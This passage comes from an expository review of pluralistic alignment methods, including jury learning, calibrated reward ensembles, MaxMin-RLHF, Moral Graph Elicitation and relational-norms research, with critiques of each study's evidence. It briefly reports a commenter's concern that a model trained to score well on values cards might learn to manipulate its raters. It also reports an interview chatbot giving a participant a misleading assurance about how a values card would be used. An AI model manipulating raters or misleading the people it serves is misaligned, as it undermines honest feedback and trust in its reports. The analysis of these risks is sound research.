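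Modeling individuals instead of groups, however, has not helped much so far. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal preferences to real choices, these added almost nothing beyond the preferences everyone shared. A group profile may therefore lose little on everyday requests, but it could lose a lot on contested questions, where it makes sense to treat membership as a first guess that a person's own choices can override.

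### Juries that vote on replies

A system can also use group membership to choose whose judgments count, without assuming that a group's members agree. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as how many members should be women. The system models each person who labelled the training data individually, so two women on a jury can disagree. It repeatedly draws juries that fit the specification, predicts how each juror would judge the case, averages the predictions within each jury, and takes the median across juries. Someone still has to decide how many seats each group deserves, but the method makes that decision visible.

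Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, extends the idea to choosing a chatbot's replies and to keeping the jury up to date. The aim is to avoid value lock-in, in which a widely used AI system holds society to the values of the time when it was trained. The proposal has three stages:

1. The developer fits low-rank reward models to many people's choices, with negative weights allowed.
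2. For each request, a language model writes several candidate replies. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Later, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the shared functions, fits weights for the new people, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

Retraining only the weights makes the third stage cheap. To stop old opinions from piling up, Freedman suggests a sliding window that keeps only the jurors from the last ω rounds of recruitment. If the population's preferences move by at most δ per round, then

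distance between jury and population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

The distance is the average amount by which the jurors' preferences would have to shift for the jury to match the population. Estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights imperfectly, and sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors. The last term measures how out of date the jury is. Jurors recruited j rounds ago come from a population that has since moved by at most jδ. The average of 0, 1, …, ω − 1 is (ω − 1)/2, so the jury lags by at most (ω − 1)δ/2, which is 2δ for a window of five rounds. A longer window reduces sampling error by making the jury larger, but it also makes the jury more out of date.

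The bound measures preferences only as far as the original reward functions can represent them. If people start to care about something those functions don't capture, such as whether a machine wrote a reply, no choice of weights can account for it, and the jury could satisfy the bound without reflecting the change.

Freedman's illustrative experiments use simulated people. These people weight six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, according to patterns that Freedman set by hand for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Juries of 30 chose among replies to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The fitted reward models agreed with the simulated people's true preferences on 86% to 91% of pairs of replies.

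Freedman compared four voting rules. Plurality picks the reply with the most first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest first choices. Copeland's rule picks the reply that wins the most head-to-head contests. The Borda count, which picks the reply with the highest average position, is the rule that ordinary reward training implicitly follows. The four rules agreed in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one question of three when the jury mixed the centuries equally.

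On the question about gender equality, the 16th-century jury always chose reply 6, while the 20th-century jury usually chose reply 8 and the 21st-century jury usually chose reply 3. In the mixed jury, plurality and instant runoff usually picked reply 6, while Borda and Copeland usually picked reply 8. The first two rules, which are based on first choices, seem to have favored the 16th-century jurors because they were the most united third of the jury, while the other two produced a compromise. The developer's choice of voting rule therefore helps determine which values win, especially when the jurors disagree.

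The experiments don't test the sliding window or involve real people. With real people, the jury would also have the weaknesses of low-rank reward models, whose weights for each person may contain little information about that person and stay the same in every situation.

### Matching the shares

A vote produces one winner, and people who wanted something else get nothing. Halpern and colleagues instead fit a set of reward functions that disagree as often as people do. Each function k has a weight αₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The share of the set that prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

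p̂ = Σ αₖ · [1 if rₖ(x, y₁) > rₖ(x, y₂), otherwise 0]

The set is pairwise calibrated if p̂ is close to p, the share of people who prefer y₁. The error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of replies.

Suppose 70% of people prefer a direct answer and 30% prefer a careful one. A single reward function that always picks a winner predicts, at best, that everyone prefers the direct answer (p̂ = 1), with a squared error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two reward functions, one favoring the direct answer with weight 0.7 and the other favoring the careful answer with weight 0.3, give p̂ = 0.7 and an error of zero.

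A Bradley-Terry model can also predict the 70% correctly, but a language model trained on its scores may give the direct answer almost every time, as in Gârbacea's 60/40 example. With two reward functions, the developer can train two language models and use the direct one for 70% of requests and the careful one for 30%, which achieves distributional pluralism. The developer could also show the user both answers, as in Overton pluralism, or pick the language model that fits what the user asked for, as in steerable pluralism.

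Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, unless P = NP. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can approximate one well, with the number of functions growing in proportion to 1/ε for an error of ε. In practice, they train one reward model on the observed shares, train the next on the remaining error, readjust the weights, and repeat. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single function that always picks a winner could achieve. That is an easy standard to meet, since a Bradley-Terry model that outputs probabilities isn't subject to the 0.09 minimum error either. Improvement tapered off at around six models.

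The observed shares are also rough estimates. One dataset has about four annotators per comparison. If the true share is 70%, the share among four random people has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4, or about 0.05. Even a perfect set of functions would appear to have that much error.

The method needs no record of who made each choice, which protects privacy and avoids assumptions about groups. But the shares don't show which preferences the same person holds. Suppose 70% of people want a short refusal for their manager and 60% want a long one for their mother. Between 30% and 60% of people could want both, as Ruth does. The error would be zero whether 30% or 60% of the functions matched Ruth's preferences. This is harmless if the system draws a new function for every request, but it matters if a user is meant to keep the same one.

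The set can also lose a small minority's views with little effect on the error. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer who wants to exclude extreme views can remove outlying functions, those that disagree with a random person far more often than the best single function does, and keep the set nearly calibrated. Suppose that 10% of people disagree with the other 90% about everything. Their function disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, and the majority's function does so 10% of the time. A developer who removes any function with more than five times the lowest disagreement rate would delete the minority's function, and the error would rise only from 0 to 0.01.

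### What each rule does to a minority

Another option is to protect the group that would otherwise do worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups people by their choices and fits a reward model to each group, alternating between assigning people to groups and refitting the models, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues later did. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward is currently lowest and updates the language model in that group's favour.

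In their experiments with two simulated groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing. In another pair of groups with the same imbalance, ordinary training produced replies that beat the starting model's 56.0% of the time for the majority and 45.0% for the minority. With MaxMin training, the rates were 57.8% and 55.6%. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the replies to only 50 prompts, so single comparisons are noisy, but the minority did better under MaxMin in all three pairs of groups.

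An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. A 70% majority and a 30% minority share a chatbot that can't tell which group a user belongs to. Reply A gives each majority member 12 units of benefit and each minority member 0. Reply B gives each majority member 8 and each minority member 20. Reply C gives everyone 11.

| Rule | What the chatbot gives | Benefit to a majority member | Benefit to a minority member |
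|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | 12 | 0 |
| Highest average | B | 8 | 20 |
| Protect the worst-off | C | 11 | 11 |
| Proportional matching | A 70% of the time, B 30% | 10.8 | 6 |

Majority rule ignores the minority, however much it stands to lose. The average favours the minority here only because its members care more. To use the average, a developer needs to know how strongly people feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't always show this.

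A rule that protects the worst-off group has a similar difficulty. Choices don't determine absolute scores, so fitted scores can't show which of two groups is worse off unless the developer decides how to put their scores on a common scale. The rule also protects a group equally whether it makes up 30% of users or 0.3%, which is attractive when the group needs accessible language but less so when it wants something most people find abhorrent.

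Proportional matching guarantees that a share of the replies will be the one the minority prefers, but not that minority users will receive them. In the example, a random user gets their favourite reply with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, compared with 0.70 under majority rule. A minority user's chance rises from 0 to 0.3, while a majority user's falls from 1 to 0.7. If the chatbot knew which reply each user wanted, it could give A to the majority and B to the minority, and every user would get their favourite. The choice of rule matters most when the system doesn't know who is asking, or when one answer has to serve everyone.

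## Asking people which value is wiser in a given context (Moral Graph Elicitation)

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, suggest asking people for the reasons behind their preferences, and then asking which of two reasons is wiser to act on in a given context. They expect people who want different replies from a chatbot to agree more about what a good reply should take into account. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, produces a moral graph, a network in which each link runs from one value to another that people judged wiser in a stated context. A model would then follow the value judged wisest for its context. Voting rules and juries, by contrast, take people's preferences as given and decide whose should prevail.

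### Values as things people attend to

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that isn't merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and intimate enough for a real conversation. Intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what the person cares about in the friendship, while being open is just a practical requirement.

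Klingefjord and colleagues then define a value more specifically as a set of things that people often attend to together when making a certain kind of choice. People must also consider attending to these things part of living well. A values card records one such set under a title and a short summary. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, directs ChatGPT to look for moments when a user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide users towards their passions. ChatGPT can't see a user's eyes in a text chat, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person may not be the best ones for a language model.

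People mean different things by a word like "honesty", so it becomes several cards. One person considers how strong the evidence for a claim is, another how the listener might misread it, and a third whether the words feel true to who they are. People with opposite preferences can also share a value. Ruth and Karim want to send their mothers opposite kinds of refusal, but both consider how their mother will take the message, so one card could represent them both.

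### Interview, story and vote

The process has six steps:

1. The participant chooses a question that a user might ask ChatGPT and says what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.
2. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asks what the participant attends to in similar choices. If the participant gives a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask for a story from the participant's life, or about someone they admire.
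3. The chatbot writes a values card, which the participant can revise. If the card matches an existing one, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits.
4. The participant looks at other people's cards and selects those that would be wise to apply to the question.
5. GPT-4 writes short stories about fictional people who used to act on one value and now act on another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser: yes, no or not sure.
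6. If most voters say yes, the system adds a link from the old value to the new one in that context.

In Moral Graph Elicitation, one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This happens when the first value captures what was really important about the second or balances it against other concerns.

For the context "when motivation is an issue", one story is about moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". Before the story, GPT-4 writes out what both values are really about (achievement and personal growth) and what the narrator came to understand about discipline. The narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted and uninspired. After chatting with a friend about astronomy, the narrator read about the subject for hours without forcing it, and concluded that curiosity leads to growth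 in a more enjoyable and lasting way.

Klingefjord and colleagues prefer Moral Graph Elicitation to a vote on values because a vote or an average would discard information about which values suit which contexts and what people have learned as their values changed.

### How votes pass along links

The system chooses among the linked values in a context by ranking them with PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Suppose the context is turning down a parent's request, and the graph contains firm boundaries (A), gentle honesty (B) and lasting trust (C). Ten of twelve voters think that someone who moved from A to B became wiser, and four of five think the same about moving from B to C. Nobody has compared A with C. By direct votes alone, B wins with ten to C's four.

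PageRank follows the links. Imagine a walker who starts at a random value. At each step the walker follows a link to a wiser value with probability 0.85, a common setting, and otherwise jumps to a random value. At C there is no link to follow, so the walker always jumps. Each value's score is the share of time the walker spends there. If t is the share that each value gets from random jumps, the scores are

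a = t, b = t + 0.85a, c = t + 0.85b

The scores must add up to 1, which gives about 0.18 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.47 for C. C scores highest because it beats B, so it also benefits from the support for B over A.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023), an earlier account of the design by the organisation behind it, defends this with an example. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser still, then Alice's vote can also count towards Carla's value, because Betty should be able to judge which value is wiser. But Alice can endorse Betty's value without trusting Betty's judgement of other values, and she might reject Carla's if asked. In the example with A, B and C, four people in effect overrule ten who may never have heard of C. The 2023 design includes a setting that controls how far votes travel, because a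 value further up the chain may be wiser but has less direct support.

If voters also judged A wiser than C, the links would form a circle and each of the three values would score one third. The designers interpret a circle as a sign that groups are defending their own interests. They would handle such a question with another procedure, such as voting, or use separate models for different groups.

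### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans representative of the population by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the work. The three questions were meant to be divisive: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The graph had 85 values and 100 links. With three stories each, participants cast at most 1,500 votes, so each link received at most 15 on average.

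| What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The merged card represented them well | 95% |
| They felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| The graph was fair | 89% |
| They gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

It isn't clear what the 89% agreed to. According to the main text, participants saw their own value next to one that voters had judged wiser and one that voters had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. An appendix describes the figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be a much stronger result, since people can accept a ranking as fair without endorsing the value ranked above theirs. The difference also matters for the ranking method, because Klingefjord and colleagues cite this result as evidence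 that votes can pass along at least one link in the graph.

For comparison, two other representative groups of 300 Americans used Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. Anthropic had earlier used it to gather public input for a chatbot's written principles. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question about legitimacy. But each of its participants had a personal interview and may simply have enjoyed the attention. They also had no model to judge. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the first report on the trial, warns that satisfaction would probably fall once a moral graph had real consequences that some people disliked.

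Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the values of people with relevant experience would rise to the top. They found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them. As more people voted, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers write in their summary that the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but this evidence covers only one value on one question. Another definition of expertise, such as having counselled pregnant women, could have picked out a different value.

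### Whether the values generalise

Participants selected the cards that would be wise to apply to their question from a set that included cards written for the other two questions. They selected cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the others 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise, so a card written about one situation can guide a model in another.

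The same numbers could mean that context hardly matters. If good advice about abortion required very different values from good advice about homework, people should have favoured the cards written for their own question. If context does hardly matter, that would weaken Klingefjord and colleagues' case against voting, which rests partly on values being highly contextual.

The way the system chose the cards makes it hard to draw either conclusion. It took the 12 most popular and the 12 newest cards, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own value, and showed the top six. To be shown, a card from another question therefore had to resemble what the participant had just said. Someone who wanted ChatGPT to help the girl think for herself might see a parenting card about helping a child do the same. If they select it, we learn little about how well parenting cards in general suit advice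 about abortion.

The graph's links also belong to contexts, such as "when advising someone in distress", rather than to the questions themselves. A value for people in distress could suit both the girl and the parent but not the user who wants a fact about January 6. Equal selection rates across the three questions neither support nor contradict this possibility. A better test would show people random cards, including some for contexts that plainly don't fit the question, and check whether they reject those.

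Even then, the results couldn't show whether one person's values change between situations, because each participant answered only one question. All of them were deciding how a chatbot should answer a stranger. A graph could include contexts such as "when refusing a parent", but this one provides no evidence on whether a value that is wise towards a manager is also wise towards a mother.

### Why there was so little conflict

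Klingefjord and colleagues give several reasons why people who disagree about abortion could still build a coherent graph. Often, one side offers a slogan, and the value behind it doesn't conflict with the other side's. In other cases, the two values apply in different contexts. When two values do conflict, both sides may accept a third that balances them. The first report on the trial describes cases in which a Republican and a Democrat started from different values and both judged the same third value wiser.

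The method can lead Ruth and Karim to agree on a card about how their mothers will take the message, but this may settle little, because they can still want opposite drafts. The model would have to know that Ruth's mother expects reasons and that a long message would worry Karim's mother, which it can't learn from the card.

If a conflict remains, the system leaves the link out. This happened about 4% of the time, although the first report lists 2 of 71 possible links, or just under 3%. The model then has no recommendation between the two values and uses its own discretion, so Klingefjord and colleagues call such a graph pluralistic.

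The 4% doesn't measure how much Americans disagree about values, because GPT-4 proposes only pairs in which one value could plausibly be a wiser version of the other. People may therefore never vote on opposed values. The first report also describes dropping links when the answers were too mixed, and its count of two includes only disputes over which value was wiser.

The stories may also influence how people vote, because GPT-4 writes them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A different story, about a child who drifted from hobby to hobby until a music teacher got her to practise every day, might have persuaded people that discipline was wiser than curiosity. The interview could influence people too, since Teng, Zhong and colleagues found in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) that even short conversations can shift values.

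Klingefjord and colleagues reply that the stories help voters judge whether a value clarifies or balances another, instead of picking the one they like. They compare this to public deliberation, where people hear reasons before they vote. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how far a convincing story can sway the result, and they suggest using real people's accounts of how their values changed. That would reduce GPT-4's influence, but people who have changed their minds also tend to describe the change favourably. Researchers could measure how much the stories sway votes by writing equally persuasive ones in both directions and showing them to separate groups.

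Some of the agreement comes from the definition of a value. The 2023 design does not count white supremacy as a value, for example, and the chatbot instead looks for a more relatable motive behind it, such as protecting one's community. The design also filters out group interests and questions on which one side has to lose, so people will agree more about what is left. The trial's question about abortion was easier to agree on than abortion itself, because it concerned how a chatbot should talk to the girl. According to the first report, Republicans and Democrats still had different views on abortion.

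Participants recognised the cards as their own, and those whose opening answers GPT-4 rated as highly ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. But one published interview shows how a card can leave out what a participant cares about most. The participant first said that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this for Christians but objected that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. The participant's final reply was "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value.

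The chatbot's assurance was misleading, because the institute wanted to build one model for everybody. The card as shown contains no such restriction. The winning value in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", stresses each person's own relationship with their faith and conscience, which is even further from what the participant had said. A developer might have good reasons to overrule this participant, but the graph makes it look as if there was no disagreement.

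Leaving out contested links has a similar effect. A missing link between two values could mean that people were split or that nobody voted, and in practice the model's developer decides what the model does. If the graph kept contested links, with the number of votes on each side, users could at least learn from the model that people disagree.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written principles neither justify an AI's answers on questions where reasonable people disagree nor make those answers politically legitimate. Their objection to crowdsourcing seems to apply to moral graphs too, unless the agreement in the graph is real.

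### Models trained on values, and "Full-Stack Alignment"

The trial produced a moral graph but did not use it to train a model. To do that, a developer would identify the context at each turn of a conversation, look up the top-ranked value for that context, and have people or another model rate possible replies by how well they follow the value's card. Training could then work much as it does with ordinary human feedback. Misidentifying the context would lead to the wrong value, which is the inference error in Pitis and colleagues' analysis.

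A funding proposal on Manifund promised a dataset, a trained model and a paper within about four to six months. The Meaning Alignment Institute lists a large synthetic moral graph for training an open model as funded and in progress. In 2024 the institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A language model generated the training data for WiseLLama by identifying what someone should attend to in each of many difficult situations and writing replies based on those considerations. WiseLLama marks which parts of its replies follow from which consideration, so users can see the values it is meant to apply.

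But WiseLLama was trained on synthetic conversations, not on the 500 Americans' graph, and the institute published no paper with it. So WiseLLama doesn't show whether people would prefer a model trained on values that the public had ranked, a question Klingefjord and colleagues had hoped to answer soon after their trial. All the trial results come from the method's designers.

A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the forum post that announced the work, doubted that values cards explain a model's good replies. The commenter argued that a language model answering according to a card relies on common sense learned from human writing, while a model trained hard to score well on the same card might learn to manipulate its raters. The commenter also warned of a feedback loop if AI systems proposed changes to the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues, however, hope that a future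 system more intelligent than humans could add values and links, which people would check.

In December 2025 the idea became part of a broader programme. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that developers need to align AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments around them. Otherwise, a user's wish for connection turns into engagement figures for a platform and then into revenue for investors. They blame this partly on two common ways of representing values:

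- A preference ordering records what someone chose but not why. If someone puts career before relationships, it looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.
- Plain text leaves too much open. A model with the instruction to be helpful, asked by a student for the answers to a take-home exam, could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" as an alternative. These models limit what can count as a value and describe how values relate, without fixing which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. A thick model might require a value to matter for its own sake, to come from a real social practice, to prove useful from many points of view, or to improve on an earlier value. Moral Graph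 Elicitation is their main worked example.

Values cards are more specific than "be helpful", but they are still text that a model has to interpret. For example, it has to work out what it means to guide someone towards their passions. The comparison with grammar is also too generous, because rules about what counts as a value can change what people are able to say. The participant who wanted to help only fellow Christians had a clear position, but it was lost when it was converted into a card.

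Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They also leave open whether Moral Graph Elicitation can work for larger and more diverse populations. The original trial included only Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues say results might differ in places such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

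## Norms that differ by relationship, and whether language models follow them

Ruth risks looking insubordinate if she refuses her manager a favour and uncaring if she refuses her mother the same favour, because people expect different things of an employee and a daughter. Brian Earp, Margaret Clark and colleagues developed the Relational Norms model, which describes these expectations and uses them to predict what people will judge to be wrong. If the model is right, an AI system could learn something about which message Ruth should send just from knowing who will read it.

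### What people expect of a relationship

In its current form, the model lists four functions that people expect relationships to serve to different degrees:

- Care: giving help because the other person needs it, without expecting anything back.
- Transaction: exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what.
- Hierarchy: coordinating people when one has legitimate authority over the other.
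- Mating: finding and keeping a sexual partner, and possibly having children.

People can also expect a relationship not to serve a particular function, such as mating in the relationship between a boss and an employee. An action seems wrong when it neglects a function the relationship is supposed to serve. Most people would blame a mother for not feeding her hungry child when she easily could, but not a restaurant owner for turning away someone who won't pay.

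Psychologists already knew that relationships matter to moral judgement. In three studies, Simpson, Laham and Fiske (2016, *Wrongness in different relationships*) found that the relationship between wrongdoer and victim substantially changed how onlookers judged an act. Other researchers described relationships by a single measure. For example, McManus, Mason and Young (2021) varied the degree of kinship in their experiments on helping.

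Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, tested whether several functions predict judgements better than a single measure. They asked a sample of 423 Americans, representative by age, race and gender, to rate how far each of 20 relationships should ideally serve each function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should). Their model had "reciprocity" where the current version has "transaction".

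| Relationship | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |
| Housemates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |
| Romantic partners | 92 | 85 | −14 | 95 |

Participants disagreed a lot, which these averages don't show. The standard deviation for care between boss and employee was 50, so many participants must have thought the two should care for each other and many that they shouldn't. Across all 20 relationships, participants disagreed most about hierarchy.

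The researchers then chose 12 everyday actions that each weaken one of the functions, such as refusing a reasonable order or walking away from someone who is crying. A new group of 1,320 Americans rated how wrong the actions were. Each person judged all 12 actions in one of ten relationships, which the researchers had picked for their different norms.

The first group's norms predicted the second group's judgements. To test other explanations, the researchers had 85 more people rate how close and how interdependent the two parties in each relationship would be, and worked out kinship themselves. The statistical model based on relational norms explained 69% of the variation in average judgements of wrongness. Separate models based on closeness, interdependence and kinship each explained 44%, and none of these three measures was a significant predictor. The identical figures suggest that the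 44% came almost entirely from other variables in the models, such as how unusual an action was.

The comparison somewhat favored relational norms, though. Closeness is one number per relationship, so on its own it can only raise or lower the predicted wrongness of all 12 actions together, while relational norms provide four numbers, one for each kind of action. A fairer comparison would have let closeness matter more for some actions than for others. Some of the predictions were also easy, since people saw little wrong in refusing someone sex in any relationship except a romantic one.

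Earp and colleagues also tested whether relationships with similar norms drew similar judgements. The correlation was 0.43 overall. By function, it was 0.69 for mating, 0.50 for care, 0.29 for hierarchy and −0.10 for reciprocity. They suspect that reciprocity failed because it combined the strict exchange expected of a customer and a seller with the mutual help expected of friends. The current model counts only strict exchange as transaction. *Author Correction* (2024) later fixed several reporting errors without changing the conclusions.

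The study gives better evidence about people's expectations than about their judgements of particular acts. Everyone in the first group rated all 20 relationships, so the results show that the same people hold different norms for different relationships. Each person in the second group judged acts in only one relationship, so the results show how average judgements differ between relationships but not how much any one person's judgement would change.

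### What a chatbot owes a lonely user

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to chatbots that act as tutors, assistants or companions. In its example, a user writes that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, declines to discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for other resources.

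If the chatbot is a mental health screener in a wellness app, this reply looks like a fault, and the user might complain to customer support. If it is a maths tutor, the reply looks like a sensible limit that keeps the lesson on track, and the user might feel embarrassed about oversharing. A reward model that saw only the two messages would have to score the reply the same in both cases, because the chatbot's role is hidden context.

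How the maths tutor should respond is debatable. Many people would expect a human teacher to do more for a pupil in distress than change the subject, but they would disagree about how much more. In the 2021 survey, women expected more care between teachers and students than men did. The chatbot's role can also be hard to identify. Earp and colleagues define it by what the chatbot "has been designed, or is being used," to do, but a chatbot's use can differ from its design. Someone may use a general-purpose chatbot as a maths tutor in the afternoon and a confidant at night without telling it that its role has changed.

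Even a chatbot with a clear role differs from a human in the same role. It doesn't get tired, and Earp and colleagues assume that current systems have no feelings and so no welfare of their own. A user therefore can't really return its care, and it provides that care only as long as it is programmed to. This creates a dilemma for developers of AI companions. Frequent reminders that the companion doesn't really care may upset users, but without them users may confide more than they otherwise would. Nobody yet knows which human norms people will apply to AI systems, so *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* calls for studies to find out.

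The company that provides the AI is usually a third party to the relationship. Earp and colleagues compare this arrangement to parents hiring a nanny. The parents and the nanny have a relationship based on pay, while the nanny and the child have one based on care and authority, within limits that the parents set. Similarly, a chatbot user has a relationship with the chatbot and a commercial one with its provider, which decides how the chatbot behaves, what it costs and when to switch it off.

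The comparison does not hold for motives. Good parents care about the child for the child's sake and would prepare the child if they had to let the nanny go. A provider may have no such concern for its users, but it gains from keeping them engaged. After an update, the AI companion Replika stopped returning users' sexual advances. In the model's terms, the provider had changed the relationship from care and mating to care alone. Some users reported that this harmed them.

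The provider's role also complicates learning from users' choices. If people prefer a companion that begs them to stay longer, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward begging. The provider benefits from this whether or not the user does. Providers have less control over models people download and run on their own computers.

### Breaking a rule for a stranger or for family

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models change their moral judgements when the relationship changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, March 2026) compared models with people on dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One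 variation spells out the good consequences of breaking the rule, one describes the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaces strangers with someone close, so the hostages become "your family".

They measured the effect of a variation as

shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | original)

They put each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the answers. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each dilemma. People chose to break the rule 57% of the time in the original versions and 69% of the time when doing so would help someone close to them, a shift of 12 percentage points. The table gives average shifts in percentage points.

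| Who judged | Consequences | Suffering | Someone close |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Closed models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Open models, under 10 billion parameters | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Open models, 10 to 100 billion | 12.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Open models, over 100 billion | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.7 |

People shifted most for relationships, while most models shifted most for consequences. The gap between people and models was largest for small models and nearly disappeared for the largest open ones, though these were only two versions of DeepSeek-V3. Newer closed models tended to shift less than older ones, so newer models aren't necessarily closer to people on this measure. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

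The human figures are uncertain too. The 95% confidence intervals run from 5 to 19 points for relationships and from 4 to 13 for consequences, and because these overlap, people's order of priorities could easily be different. The models' averages come from 108 dilemmas, while the people's come from 20. Most of the people surveyed were young Europeans.

A model's average shift can match people's even if the model shifts on different dilemmas, so Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether models shifted on the same dilemmas as people did. For changes in relationship, the correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.47. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only one of the 22 models reached that level. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted agreement on the shifts.

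People and models differed most clearly in individual cases. People's judgements changed a lot when a relationship turned an observer into a carer, for example when breaking the law would help a parent instead of a stranger. Many models' judgements changed less or inconsistently. When a dilemma included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three variations had a strong effect on people's judgements but almost none on the models'. Sauter and Schirmer think this is because developers train models to follow instructions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the command. If they are right, an employer's instruction could make an assistant ignore relationships that its users consider important.

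Developers can adjust this sensitivity. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on pairs of dilemmas with and without someone close, and averaged the differences in its internal activations to get a direction s. They then added a multiple of s to the model's activations h while it was answering:

h → h + αs

With α = 0, the fitted shift for relationships was 5.8 points, and each unit of α added about 1.7. Raising α from −5 to 5 therefore moved the shift from about −3 to 14 points. Scores on tests of general ability fell by one to three points. A developer could lower the model's sensitivity to relationships for a legal tool and raise it for a personal assistant. But the adjustment only changes how much closeness matters, and doesn't teach the model how Ruth's obligations to her manager differ from those to her mother.

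### Reporting a friend to the police

In April, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) described a test in which someone witnesses a crime, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes were assault, fraud and burglary, each at four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranged from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000. The researchers put three questions about each case to six models, using 1,296 prompts in all:

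- Is it right to report it?
- Do people report it?
- Do you report it?

All six models chose reporting more often when the crime was worse and less often when the relationship to the culprit was closer. On average, they judged reporting to be right, and decided to report, more than 90% of the time. But they predicted that people would report only about half the time, and closeness affected these predictions much more than it affected the models' judgments and decisions. For example, when a best friend burgled a house, OpenAI's o3-mini judged it right to report him but predicted that people wouldn't, because of loyalty.

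The researchers conclude that the models can represent loyalty as a reason not to report a friend but don't act on it. The wording of the prompts could also explain the result. The prompts describe the culprit as "their best friend", meaning the witness's, but the question is whether "you" would report the incident. Read literally, the question is about someone else's friend, so loyalty gives the model little reason not to report. Asking about "your best friend" would have been a better test.

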